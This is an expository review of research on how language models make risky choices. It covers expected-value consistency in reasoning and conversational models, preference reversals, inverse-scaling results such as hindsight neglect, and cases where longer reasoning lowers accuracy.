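When a question states the odds, models trained for reasoning choose the option with the higher expected value far more reliably than conversational models do. Most of the difference comes from consistency, since a reasoning model usually makes the same choice when the options are swapped or when the question is about losing money instead of winning it, whereas a conversational model often changes its answer. In many models, the advantage shrinks when they have to work out the odds from past results, and even at high reasoning settings, models can rank two gambles differently depending on how they are asked. It is much less clear whether reasoning training also changes how much risk a model will accept.

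The most detailed evidence comes from Ge and colleagues, who presented their study in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. Seven of the models were commercial, seven were open, and six were checkpoints of Olmo 3 saved partway through its post-training.

### Three gambles asked in 324 ways

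The study uses only three pairs of gambles: a 33% chance of $100 against a 34% chance of $96, an 80% chance of $5,000 against a sure $3,500, and a 10% chance of $7 against a 20% chance of $4. Each pair also has a loss version with the same amounts and probabilities, so the better option in the gain version becomes the worse one.

Six of the questions state the odds. In another 48, the model sees a history of past payoffs for each option and has to infer the odds. These histories contain 20 or 100 outcomes, and the team drew four random sets at each length. Every question appears with the options in both orders and with three instructions: give only the choice, add one sentence of explanation, or add a brief mathematical explanation. That makes 324 prompts, and each model answered every one ten times.

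The study presents gambles in many ways but uses only three pairs of them. Ge and colleagues resampled the answers 1,000 times, and their main result held (p < 0.001). But the resampling reused the same three pairs, so it cannot show that the result would hold for other gambles.

For each question, the team calculated how often a model chose a given option, then correlated these rates with the choices of economicus, their imaginary maximiser of expected payoff. The correlations were between 0.86 and 1 for the three commercial reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), below 0.5 for the four conversational ones (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), and 0.14 for people.

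The models also fell into two groups when the team compared them with one another. Correlations were above 0.8 within each group and typically 0.6 or lower between the groups. Reasoning models from different companies chose alike, even though the companies train them separately. Neither group chose much like people, and the closest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with human choices.

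Rewording the opening of the prompt had little effect on how the models grouped. Across three wordings and eight models, the average correlation was 0.91 among reasoning models and 0.31 between reasoning and conversational models.

### Steadier choices, with an uncertain effect on risk attitude

The open models allow a better comparison than the commercial pairs, which differ in more than reasoning training. The table gives the parameters that Ge and colleagues fitted to the choices with stated odds. A model that consistently maximised expected value would have σ and γ equal to 1 and a very high β. The fitting procedure kept β between 0.01 and 1,000.

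| Model | σ | γ | β for gains | β for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, conversational | 0.84 | 0.75 | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematical | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3 30B, conversational | 0.94 | 0.85 | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 0.87 | 0.81 | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B, conversational | 0.88 | 0.81 | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

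In all three families, β is many times higher in the reasoning model than in its conversational counterpart. The two conversational Qwen models have a β of 0.01 for losses, so they choose between losses almost at random, which their reasoning counterparts almost never do. σ and γ hardly differ within the Qwen pairs. DeepSeek's commercial pair shows a similar pattern. Both models have a σ of 0.86, but β for gains is 181 for the conversational model and 832 for the reasoning one.

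A model can have a low β without answering at random. Ge and colleagues separately measured how consistently each model chose the same option across ten answers to the same prompt, and all the commercial models were fairly consistent. But the conversational ones were inconsistent across versions of a question, especially when the options changed places. The fitted formula ignores the order of the options, so a model that always chose the first one would appear to choose at random. The rise in β is therefore at least partly due to models becoming less sensitive to details that shouldn't matter.

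The σ column is weaker evidence. Olmo's reasoning model appears risk-seeking over gains, with a σ of 1.33, and GPT-5.1 appears mildly risk-averse, with a σ of 0.87 and a γ of 0.81. But the 95% interval for GPT-5.1's σ, 1.28 to 1.35, excludes the estimate itself. This happens because three pairs of gambles cannot distinguish the two models' fitted values. Someone with either set of values would pick the gamble with the higher expected value in all three pairs. Yet for an even chance of 20 tokens, the certainty equivalent would be about 8.7 tokens with GPT-5.1's values and about 11.7 with Olmo's. The stated-odds gambles show that reasoning models are steadier, but leave their attitude to risk largely undetermined.

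A larger set of gambles gives some idea of that attitude. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often seven models took a gamble when its expected value was above, equal to or below that of the sure option. GPT-4o mini, a conversational model, took 83% of the favourable gambles and 54% of the unfavourable ones. GPT-5 nano, from OpenAI's later reasoning series, took 99.9% of the favourable gambles and 0.2% of the unfavourable ones, and GPT-5.2 took 99% and 3%.

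When the two options had the same expected value, GPT-5 nano gambled 14% of the time and GPT-5.2 28%. These models seem to follow expected value when it favours one option and to lean towards the sure thing when the expected values are equal. This caution doesn't lower their expected payoff. But the models compared come from several generations, so reasoning training is only one possible cause of the difference from GPT-4o mini.

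### Which stage of training makes the difference?

Ge and colleagues used the published Olmo 3 checkpoints to look for the training stage where the two kinds of model diverge. Both go through supervised tuning on example answers, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. The table gives β for the 7-billion-parameter models, first for gains and then for losses.

| Checkpoint | Stated odds | Histories |
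|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, after supervised tuning | 1,000 and 509 | 22 and 11 |
| Reasoning, after preference tuning | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 824 |
| Reasoning, final | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 466 |
| Conversational, after supervised tuning | 309 and 130 | 1.4 and 0.01 |
| Conversational, after preference tuning | 320 and 142 | 2.9 and 0.07 |
| Conversational, final | 215 and 121 | 4.8 and 1.3 |

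When the odds are stated, the gap is already present after supervised tuning, and the later stages change it little. Ge and colleagues therefore hypothesize that supervised tuning may be the main source of the gap, but the evidence for this is fairly weak.

However, the training stage that matters may depend on the model's size and the task. When the 7B reasoning model had to infer the odds from histories (the table's last column), its choices became highly predictable only after preference tuning. The 32B model was already fairly steady after supervised tuning, with values of 418 and 355.

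The order of training is a bigger problem, because the conversational model started from the reasoning model's supervised checkpoint and so had also had supervised training in reasoning. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' technical report, this starting point improved its benchmark scores. The developers then trained it on examples without reasoning traces, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. The table therefore shows that a second round of tuning, on direct answers, made a reasoning model less steady. Showing that the first round had made it steady would require testing the model from before any post-training, which Ge and colleagues did not do.

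The two versions also differ when they answer, since only the reasoning version writes out its working. The advantage could come from the working itself, and training might matter only because it gets the model to do it. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) separated these explanations on other tasks by inserting an empty reasoning block, which forced the reasoning Olmo models to skip their working. Accuracy fell by 18% on a set of school mathematics problems and by 32% on harder geometry. The variety of the models' final answers did not recover, so the narrowing of their output must be a lasting effect of training.

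This narrowing alone cannot explain the reasoning model's high β values, although both mean that a model keeps giving the same kind of answer. Karouzos and colleagues found that the finished 7B reasoning model kept 38% of the original variety and the conversational one 34%. Yet the two models' β values for the gambles with stated odds differ by a factor of five to eight. The fall in accuracy makes the working a likelier cause, and running the gambles with the working suppressed would test this.

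Ge and colleagues conclude more broadly from the open models that training in mathematical reasoning is the key difference between the two groups. Every model with such training did fall in the reasoning group. Their strongest evidence is probably the Qwen2.5 pair, in which a mathematical model with 7 billion parameters followed expected value much more closely than the conversational model of the same size. Size seems to matter less here, since the 7B and 32B reasoning versions of Olmo had the same fitted parameters when the odds were stated.

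### When the model has to infer the odds

Outside the laboratory, decision-makers more often have a record of past results than a list of probabilities. People choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when they read them, which psychologists call the description–experience gap. Ge and colleagues gave models a finished record to read, which removes the complications of learning by trial and error. They call the difference between choices based on such a record and choices based on stated probabilities the description–history gap.

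Every commercial model's choices matched those of economicus less closely when the model was given histories. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. People's choices, by contrast, came closer to expected value.

Open reasoning models lost much more of their advantage than commercial ones did, especially at 7 billion parameters, but they still agreed with economicus more than their conversational counterparts did. A shortage of memory doesn't explain the losses, because many models did better with 100 outcomes than with 20.

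The decline took different forms. Qwen2.5's mathematical model became much less steady in its choices, with β falling from 1,000 to 7 for gains and from 403 to 0.8 for losses. The 7B reasoning Olmo stayed almost perfectly steady but moved away from expected value. Its fitted σ was 0.73 and its γ was 0.71. A chooser with those values would always take a certain $3,500 over an 80% chance of $5,000, giving up $500 in expectation each time. The interval for σ is wide (0.47 to 1.11), so this example is only illustrative.

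The histories also give better estimates of the commercial models' attitudes to risk, because each random history has its own frequencies and so adds a separate gamble to the data used for fitting. The three commercial reasoning models had σ values from 0.98 to 1.01 with narrow intervals, which is close to risk neutrality. The conversational models' σ values ranged from 0.83 to 1.57, with no common lean towards caution or boldness, and their β values were so low that σ describes only a faint tendency.

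In these questions a model could still count the outcomes and get exact frequencies. It is harder to judge the chance that a business will fail or a drug will work. A later section covers whether reasoning models are overconfident in such judgements.

### Asking a model to explain itself

Telling a conversational model to reason may provide some of the benefits of reasoning training, but the effect depends on the prompt and the model. Ge and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to expected value. Asking for a mathematical explanation often led to worse choices than asking for one sentence, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with no explanation.

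Reasoning models varied more in how they responded to the instruction. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5's mathematical model and the 7B reasoning Olmo barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the same pattern as the conversational models, and the larger open reasoning models changed markedly when the prompt asked for mathematics.

Ge and colleagues suggest that conversational models, which lack training in mathematical reasoning, write more but do not reason better when asked for an explanation. The prompt's wording may also have contributed. It asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, and a language model writes in order, so an explanation that follows the letter comes too late to improve the choice. The team acknowledges that it did not separate explaining before choosing from explaining afterwards. This difference in order may explain why the early OpenAI models in the previous section did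 benefit from writing out their reasoning, which they did before answering.

Reasoning before the answer doesn't always help either. Buchanan and Foster also ran their portfolio experiment without the single-letter format, telling four small open models to explain their reasoning first. All four then followed their own preferences more closely, but Gemma 2 hardly changed, while Llama 3.1 8B improved by a factor of almost five. Risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two. Similarly, Ge and colleagues found that reasoning training made choices more predictable without consistently changing the attitude to risk.

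The effect of position, however, got stronger in all four models. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and about 14 with it (the fitted position effect divided by the fitted strength of preference). Qwen3 8B switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second. Ge and colleagues found that models trained for reasoning were indifferent to the order of the options, but prompting these four models to reason did not make them so.

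Position affects choices more when the options are closer in value. When Buchanan and Foster used the single-letter format, position decided none of the choices in which one portfolio was clearly better, 14% of those that traded return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios that the model valued equally.

### Do reasoning models have coherent preferences?

Tak and colleagues tested coherence directly, using the four axioms of expected utility theory. For completeness, they asked each question twice with the options in reverse order and counted a change of answer as a failure. For transitivity, they asked about every pair among three options and looked for cycles. For continuity, they offered a sure $20 against a gamble that paid $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in five-point steps. A coherent chooser should switch to the gamble only once. For independence,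 they mixed the same third outcome into both options and checked whether the preference stayed the same.

Models scored higher with thinking on than with it off, across model families and sizes. The advantage is less impressive for continuity and independence, because those prompts told the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model can pass these tests by following that instruction, whatever preferences it would have had without it. One of the independence questions offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. That is much easier than the Allais choices, which can lead people to accept a lower expected payoff in exchange for certainty.

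The team's gambling test included no such instruction. Models chose between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose expected value was between 15% lower and 15% higher. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's expected value became higher. It showed almost no distortion of probabilities and little loss aversion. Models that answered without thinking often gambled at nearly the same rate regardless of expected value.

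Tak and colleagues conclude that there is no sound basis for using models without built-in reasoning in economic settings. Their results support this for the small open models they tested, but it is too strong as a general rule. For example, GPT-5.6 made almost perfectly risk-neutral choices on the token gamble when Mikaelson and colleagues tested it with built-in reasoning switched off.

With thinking on, most models still nearly always preferred to bet on an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls over one with an unknown mix. This is odd but not necessarily a mistake, since both urns paid only for red and a model might suspect that the unknown urn held fewer red balls. It would be incoherent to avoid the unknown urn both when red pays and when black pays.

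The prices that models put on everyday objects are harder to defend. People usually ask more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it, and every model that Tak and colleagues tested did the reverse. On average, Qwen3-4B would sell an item such as a mug or an umbrella for $5.17 and pay $7.89 for the same thing. The human pattern mostly prevents trades, but a trader could buy an item from Qwen3-4B and sell it straight back for a profit of $2.72, as many times as the model allowed. The team suspects that training to be helpful has led models to name a fair price when they sell. The selling price stayed below the buying price even when the team described the item as an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy.

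### Reasoning can make an emotional prompt more powerful

Tak and colleagues found that thinking made the effect of induced emotion on decisions stronger, even though the order of options has little effect on reasoning models. They induced emotions in some tests by prompting the model to act as a person feeling, for example, fear. In others, they left the prompt unchanged and added a vector (a list of numbers) derived from emotional writing to the model's internal activations.

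After a prompt for moderate fear, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, however good the odds. A prompt for anger made it gamble more, even when gambling was the worse choice. Injected vectors had milder effects, and the model still gambled more as the gamble improved. On many tasks, neither the prompts nor the vectors changed much besides the tone of the answer unless thinking was on.

The reasoning traces suggest why the prompts had such extreme effects. The model typically noted that the user wanted it to express fear, considered what a frightened person would do, and chose accordingly. It treated the emotion as part of its instructions. If the user did want a frightened character, this is correct behaviour, and the choices are little evidence of the model's own attitude to risk. But the same text could come from someone the model isn't acting for, such as a seller whose message it reads while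 handling a purchase. If the model reasons from that text in the same way, it may make a bad decision even though it reasons carefully.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Suppose someone can choose between a 90% chance of $10 and a 30% chance of $30, which both have an expected value of $9. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people offered this sort of choice often pick the bet they are more likely to win, but ask a higher price to sell the bet with the larger prize. One explanation is that choosing draws attention to the probabilities, while naming a price draws attention to the payoffs, which are also in dollars.

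Such a preference reversal can cost money. Suppose someone prefers the likelier win but values it at $8 and the bigger win at $10. A trader can sell them the bigger win for $10, let them exchange it for the likelier win, and buy that back for $8. The person then has the same gambles as before and $2 less.

In a preregistered experiment from 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern. Each model chose between the gambles in 28 pairs and, in separate sessions with no memory of the choice, named a selling price for each gamble. It did this ten times at its lowest reasoning setting and ten times at its highest. If q is the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and r is the probability that the model prices the safer gamble higher (with a tie counting as half), then the rate of inconsistency is

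q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r

A model that chooses the safer gamble 90% of the time (q) but prices it higher only 40% of the time (r) will be inconsistent 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%, of the time if its choices and prices are independent. Some of that could be chance, since answers that vary from run to run will sometimes disagree. But however the choices and prices are paired, they must disagree at least |q − r|, or 50%, of the time.

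| Average of the four models | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent in total | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Unavoidable minimum | 34.2% | 27.1% |

More reasoning reduced inconsistency in all four models, most in Claude Opus 4.7 and least in GPT-5.5. Most of the reduction was in the part that chance could explain, which is the gap between total inconsistency and the unavoidable minimum. This gap fell by three quarters, from 14.2 points to 3.6, while the minimum fell by only a fifth. Ge and colleagues similarly found that reasoning models differed from conversational ones mainly in steadiness. At the highest reasoning setting, the remaining inconsistency was almost entirely systematic.

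The models could compare gambles when one was better in every respect, and inconsistency was low in eight such pairs. Inconsistency appeared when the safer gamble had better odds and the riskier one had a bigger prize. All four models can reason at length, so the experiment measures the effect of more reasoning while answering. It can't show what the training contributes because it includes no conversational model for comparison.

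Some of the remaining inconsistency may be harmless. A number of the pairs had nearly equal expected values, and prices within 25 cents of each other counted as ties. A perfectly risk-neutral model might give both gambles in such a pair the same price and, when forced to choose, take the safer one. Its q would be 1 and its r 0.5, so the formula would rate it 50% inconsistent. That inconsistency would be unavoidable and entirely in the direction typical of people, but no trader could profit from it. The habit is also realistic, since the models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* often took the sure option when expected values were equal.

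The 30.7% total therefore probably overstates how often these models could lose money through preference reversals, and the headline rates don't separate true reversals from ties. Pairs with clearly different expected values would give a cleaner measure, because a risk-neutral model would choose the better gamble and price it higher, showing no reversals.

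## In which tests have larger models done worse?

Larger models have done worse than smaller ones in a few tests that involve risk or probability. In the best-known case, from 2022 and 2023, models judged bets by their outcomes. Larger models did this more than small ones, but the trend reversed among the very largest. A study from January 2026 found that newer and larger models gave more human-like, less rational answers to questions about preferences, but it tested only models from 2024 or earlier. The most recent cases mainly involve longer reasoning rather than larger models.

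### Judging a bet by its result

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. It drew 99 entries and gave prizes to eleven (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023). One winner, an anonymous entry called hindsight neglect, is about bets.

Each question describes a bet and its result, then asks whether the bettor made the right decision. Suppose David has a 10% chance of winning $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100. The expected value of the bet is

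0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 100 = −85 dollars

David plays and wins $50. He was lucky, but playing was still a bad decision, so the correct answer is no. People find such questions easy. Paid reviewers agreed with the intended answer to every question in a random sample.

Before each test question, the model reads ten correctly solved examples. In these examples, every bet with a positive expected value won and every bet with a negative expected value lost. The examples therefore fit two rules equally well: answer yes if the expected value was positive, or answer yes if the bettor won money. In the test questions, the two rules always give opposite answers, so a model that follows expected value scores 100%, one that follows the outcome scores 0%, and one that guesses scores about 50%.

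McKenzie and colleagues tested models from several developers. The smallest models scored about 50%, and scores fell below that once training used roughly 10²² arithmetic operations. Guessing can't produce a score well below 50%, so these larger models must have been basing their answers on how the bets turned out.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, suggest this might happen because the task contains an easier "distractor task", which is to understand how the bet turned out. In their explanation, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the easier one, and large models can ignore it and analyse the expected value.

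A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a model can always tell who won, but gets the sign of an expected value right only 80% of the time. The result rule then fits all ten examples. The expected-value rule, as this model applies it, has only a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of fitting all ten, so the examples favour the result rule by about nine to one. If the model gets the sign right 99% of the time, that chance rises to 90%. The examples then hardly favour either rule, and the words "right decision" can determine which one the model uses. Wei and colleagues did not test their explanation directly.

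They did test four sizes of PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| PaLM size | Training operations | Ten examples only | With a solved test question added | With its reasoning written out too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 46.7 | 54.0 | 54.9 |
| 8 billion | 3.7 × 10²² | 20.0 | 14.0 | 56.5 |
| 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 44.8 | 61.3 | 90.8 |
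| 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 88.3 | 86.7 | 97.1 |

Wei and colleagues call the trend U-shaped because the scores in the third column fall and then rise. A model that follows the result with probability q and otherwise guesses would score (1 − q)/2. If the 8-billion-parameter model behaved this way, it followed the result about 60% of the time to score 20%.

The added test question is a counterexample to the result rule because its outcome and its expected value support opposite answers. It did not help the 8-billion-parameter model, whereas written reasoning brought that model up to chance and the next larger one to 91%. The medium-sized models therefore seem to have had trouble with the calculation as well as with working out which rule to apply. However, a single counterexample was a weak correction because the prompt still contained twenty examples that fit the wrong rule.

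OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows accuracy falling across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then rising to 100% for GPT-4. McKenzie and colleagues were not sure that GPT-4 belonged to the same series, so something other than size could have caused the rise.

More training on the same text could also make a model worse. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight open Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. Accuracy on hindsight neglect fell during training, and faster in the larger models. This is better evidence than a comparison of different developers' models, since all eight learned from the same collection of text. The largest Pythia was trained with about 2 × 10²² operations, close to the level at which other series fell below chance and far below that at which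 PaLM recovered.

Recent models no longer have much trouble with the hindsight neglect test. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave it to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, and most of them answered almost perfectly, however long they reasoned. The questions have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training, but models of that generation can also do the arithmetic easily.

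The task still shows that extrapolating from small models can mislead, since anyone who had tested only PaLM's two smallest models would have predicted that larger ones would judge bets even worse. It also differs from ordinary gambles because the model has to learn from examples what counts as a good decision, rather than choose a bet itself. If the good decisions in those examples happened to turn out well, the model can learn the wrong rule.

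### Human-like preferences, rational beliefs

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, provides the most direct evidence that greater capability can make economic choices less rational. It tests twelve models from four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama) and compares a large recent model in each family with a smaller recent one and a large older one.

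The models answered sixteen questions that psychologists and economists had used to reveal human biases. Six were about preferences, such as attitudes to losses, unknown odds and delay. Ten were about beliefs, such as whether a coin that has landed heads several times is more likely to land tails next. Each model answered every question 100 times. The researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like (irrational in the way most people are) or neither.

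One of the preference questions, taken from Kahneman and Tversky, has two versions. In the first, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between a sure $500 and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, a person who has just received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for sure and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the sure option leaves the person with $1,500 and the gamble leaves them with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people still take the sure option in the first version and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 answers, while Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both versions.

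The table counts the questions on which each large recent model gave a clear majority of answers of one kind.

| Model | Preferences: human-like (of 6) | Preferences: rational (of 6) | Beliefs: rational (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions rationally, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

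Across the four families, the large recent models were 23 percentage points less likely than the older ones to answer a preference question rationally and 27 points more likely to give the human-like answer. They were 41 points more likely to answer a belief question rationally. Larger models were also 33 points less likely than smaller ones to answer preference questions rationally and 24 points more likely to answer belief questions rationally. They were about 22 points more likely to give human-like answers to preference questions, but this difference was not statistically significant.

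A further weakness of the comparison by size is that Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although GPT-4o's size is not public. GPT-4o also scores slightly higher than GPT-4 on MMLU, the academic exam that Mazeika and colleagues used to rank models by capability. Only the Llama pair has published sizes and similar training data.

### A forecasting task and an investment task

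Famous questions may be a poor guide to new problems, so the team added two tasks based on recent experiments in economics. In the forecasting task, models saw a chart of 40 past values and predicted the next ones. Each value depended on the one before it:

xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + random noise

If ρ is 0, past values don't help predict future ones, and if ρ is 1, every shock is permanent. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the next value as if they had estimated ρ about correctly. Their smaller counterparts, like people, forecast as if the series were more persistent than it was. But the large models made the same mistake when forecasting five steps ahead, or when the prompt gave the formula behind the series.

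The investment task used price charts for 1,000 American stocks. A model had 1,000 units of money and decided how much to put into each stock for a year, leaving the rest in a bank account. In the original experiment, people invested more when the days that stood out on the chart had high returns, a tendency called visual salience. An algorithm that predicts where people look determines how much weight each day gets. Bini and colleagues report that larger models' investments depended more on visual salience than smaller models' did.

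Their estimates support a weaker conclusion. Adding the effect in the smaller models to the extra effect in the larger ones gives −0.002 for GPT-4, +0.017 for Claude 3 Opus and −0.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only the Claude figure has the same sign as the effect in humans. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro still invested slightly less when salient returns were high, though the decrease was smaller than in their smaller counterparts. The same regressions include a measure of how attractive each stock's past returns would look to an investor who followed prospect theory. The larger models were less human-like on this measure, with GPT-4 responding to it only a third as strongly as GPT-4o, and Claude 3 Opus also responding less than Claude 3 Haiku.

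### Telling a model to be a rational investor

Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases by telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, which is small compared with the differences between models. Telling the models to act as real-world retail investors lowered the share on preference questions by 3.9 points.

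More elaborate instructions did not help. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no improvement on the three questions that test prospect theory. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it described, cut rational answers by 29 points and raised human-like ones by 20.

Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information overloads the models. The answer format may also have contributed. The models had to give their choice before their explanation, so any written calculation came too late to help, as may also have happened in the study by Ge and colleagues. But the summary of human mistakes is in the prompt before the model chooses, and it describes the same answers that the model is warned to avoid.

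### Why the older and newer studies disagree

These findings seem to contradict the studies in earlier sections, in which newer models moved towards expected value and reasoning models behaved very little like people. Part of the conflict arises because the studies compare models from different periods. Bini and colleagues count GPT-4o among their advanced models, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues use it as the older model in their GPT pair. Both studies would be right if models' preferences became more human-like up to 2024 and less so afterwards.

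The studies also score different things. In their original forms, three of the six preference questions give a risk-neutral chooser no reason to prefer any option. In the question about $1,000 and $2,000, every option has the same expected final wealth. The question on probability weighting comes from a pair of problems that compare a 0.1% chance of 5,000 with a sure 5, first as gains and then as losses, and the expected values are again equal. The question on unknown odds is much like the urn choice that Tak and colleagues posed, and someone with no reason to expect either colour is indifferent. A model that maximises expected value could therefore give the human-like answer to the questions on final wealth and unknown odds without making a mistake. Most gambles in the later studies have a better option, so a model can do well on them and still look biased on the preference questions.

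The twelve models probably did so badly on preferences mainly because none of them had reasoning training. In the study by Ge and colleagues, reasoning models treated gains and losses far more consistently than conversational ones. But the lack of reasoning training cannot explain why Claude 3 Opus was more human-like than Claude 2, which had none either. Such training also would not remove every bias on the list, since the small reasoning models in that urn test still usually avoided the unknown odds.

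Memorisation could explain why larger models became more rational about beliefs but more human-like about preferences. The questions appear in famous papers, and larger models memorise more of their training text. Textbooks give the correct answer when they discuss a belief question, such as one about coin tosses, but report what most people chose when they discuss a preference question. Memorisation would also explain the harmful effect of the prospect-theory summary and the much weaker shift in preferences on the investment task, which did not reuse a famous question. But it can't fully explain the improvement on beliefs, because the forecasting task used newly simulated series and the large models still predicted the next value better. The obvious test is to ask these twelve models the same questions with new amounts and new stories, but nobody has done this yet.

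Bini and colleagues conjecture that tuning on human feedback made the larger and newer models more human-like. Their study can't separate this cause from others, because all twelve models had some tuning of this kind and the study didn't measure how much each received. McKenzie and colleagues found some evidence that such tuning can do harm. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, models tuned on human feedback were more likely to correct a misspelt sentence that they should have copied exactly, and the problem grew more steeply with size. But developers kept using human feedback after 2024, and models' choices still moved closer to expected value, so if feedback did make preferences more human-like, something later outweighed that effect.

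The small number of questions is the most serious reason to doubt the trend in preferences. Claude 2 gave one human-like answer and Claude 3 Opus gave four, a difference of only three questions. Asking each question 100 times adds little evidence, because the large models gave the same kind of answer all 100 times in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and preference question. The team clustered the standard errors by question to allow for this, but that method is unreliable with only six clusters. The trend in beliefs is more convincing, since it rests on ten questions and a separate forecasting task and agrees with later work. The trend in preferences describes how some conversational models answered a few well-known questions, so it is not a good basis for predicting how a 2026 model will choose between investments.

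### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Larger models still do worse on some tests, though the recent examples don't involve gambles. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found that smaller models that process both images and text beat larger ones in a minority of comparisons, especially on spatial reasoning and visual perception. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems and found that small models did better than large ones on 7.7% of them. When Hakim asked for brief answers to those problems, the large models' accuracy rose by 26 points and the small models' fell by 3. Some of the improvement may be regression to the mean, since Hakim selected problems on which the large models had done badly. Still, the result suggests that large models sometimes miss problems they could have solved with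 a shorter answer.

Gema and colleagues looked for the same problem in reasoning models by comparing shorter and longer reasoning. In one set of tests, they asked for a specified amount of reasoning, up to 16,384 tokens for the Claude models. In the other, they had each model answer every question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones.

Their simplest task surrounds a trivial question with irrelevant probabilities. In one prompt, "you" have a board game and a video game, with a 13% probability that they are imported and a 61% probability that they came from certain friends. The total is very unlikely to exceed 38 and is probably even, and the question is how many games there are. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered 2. With the longest reasoning allowance, it considered 2 several times, but concluded that such precise percentages must matter and answered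 26, which is 13 times 2.

Claude Opus 4's accuracy over the whole task fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, in both kinds of test. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers when the prompt contained five distractions. This larger drop is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning because it did not appear when the team set the amount of reasoning. R1 may have written more when it was already likely to answer wrongly. OpenAI's o3 stayed accurate throughout.

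Irrelevant material lowered accuracy mainly when it resembled the problem. Numbers and computer code distracted models in counting tasks, but remarks about philosophy or human psychology lowered accuracy by two points at most. This is a concern for financial decisions because most of the irrelevant material in a report or prospectus is also numerical.

Models also misapplied solutions they had learned. The team wrote trivial questions in the style of famous puzzles, including one based on the birthday paradox, which concerns how likely two people in a room are to share a birthday. The prompt described a room of people with a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday and asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the puzzle and tried to solve it instead of answering "one". Adding more distractions helped o3, apparently by making the puzzle harder to recognise. Such recognition makes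 it more plausible that memorisation explains Bini and colleagues' results, but doesn't prove it.

In a third task, which was closer to forecasting, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. For a student whose true grade was 7.3 out of 10, it predicted 7.2 with no reasoning, 6.7 with a little and 5 with a lot. The student had reported nine hours of physical activity a day, and the model speculated about exhaustion in increasing detail.

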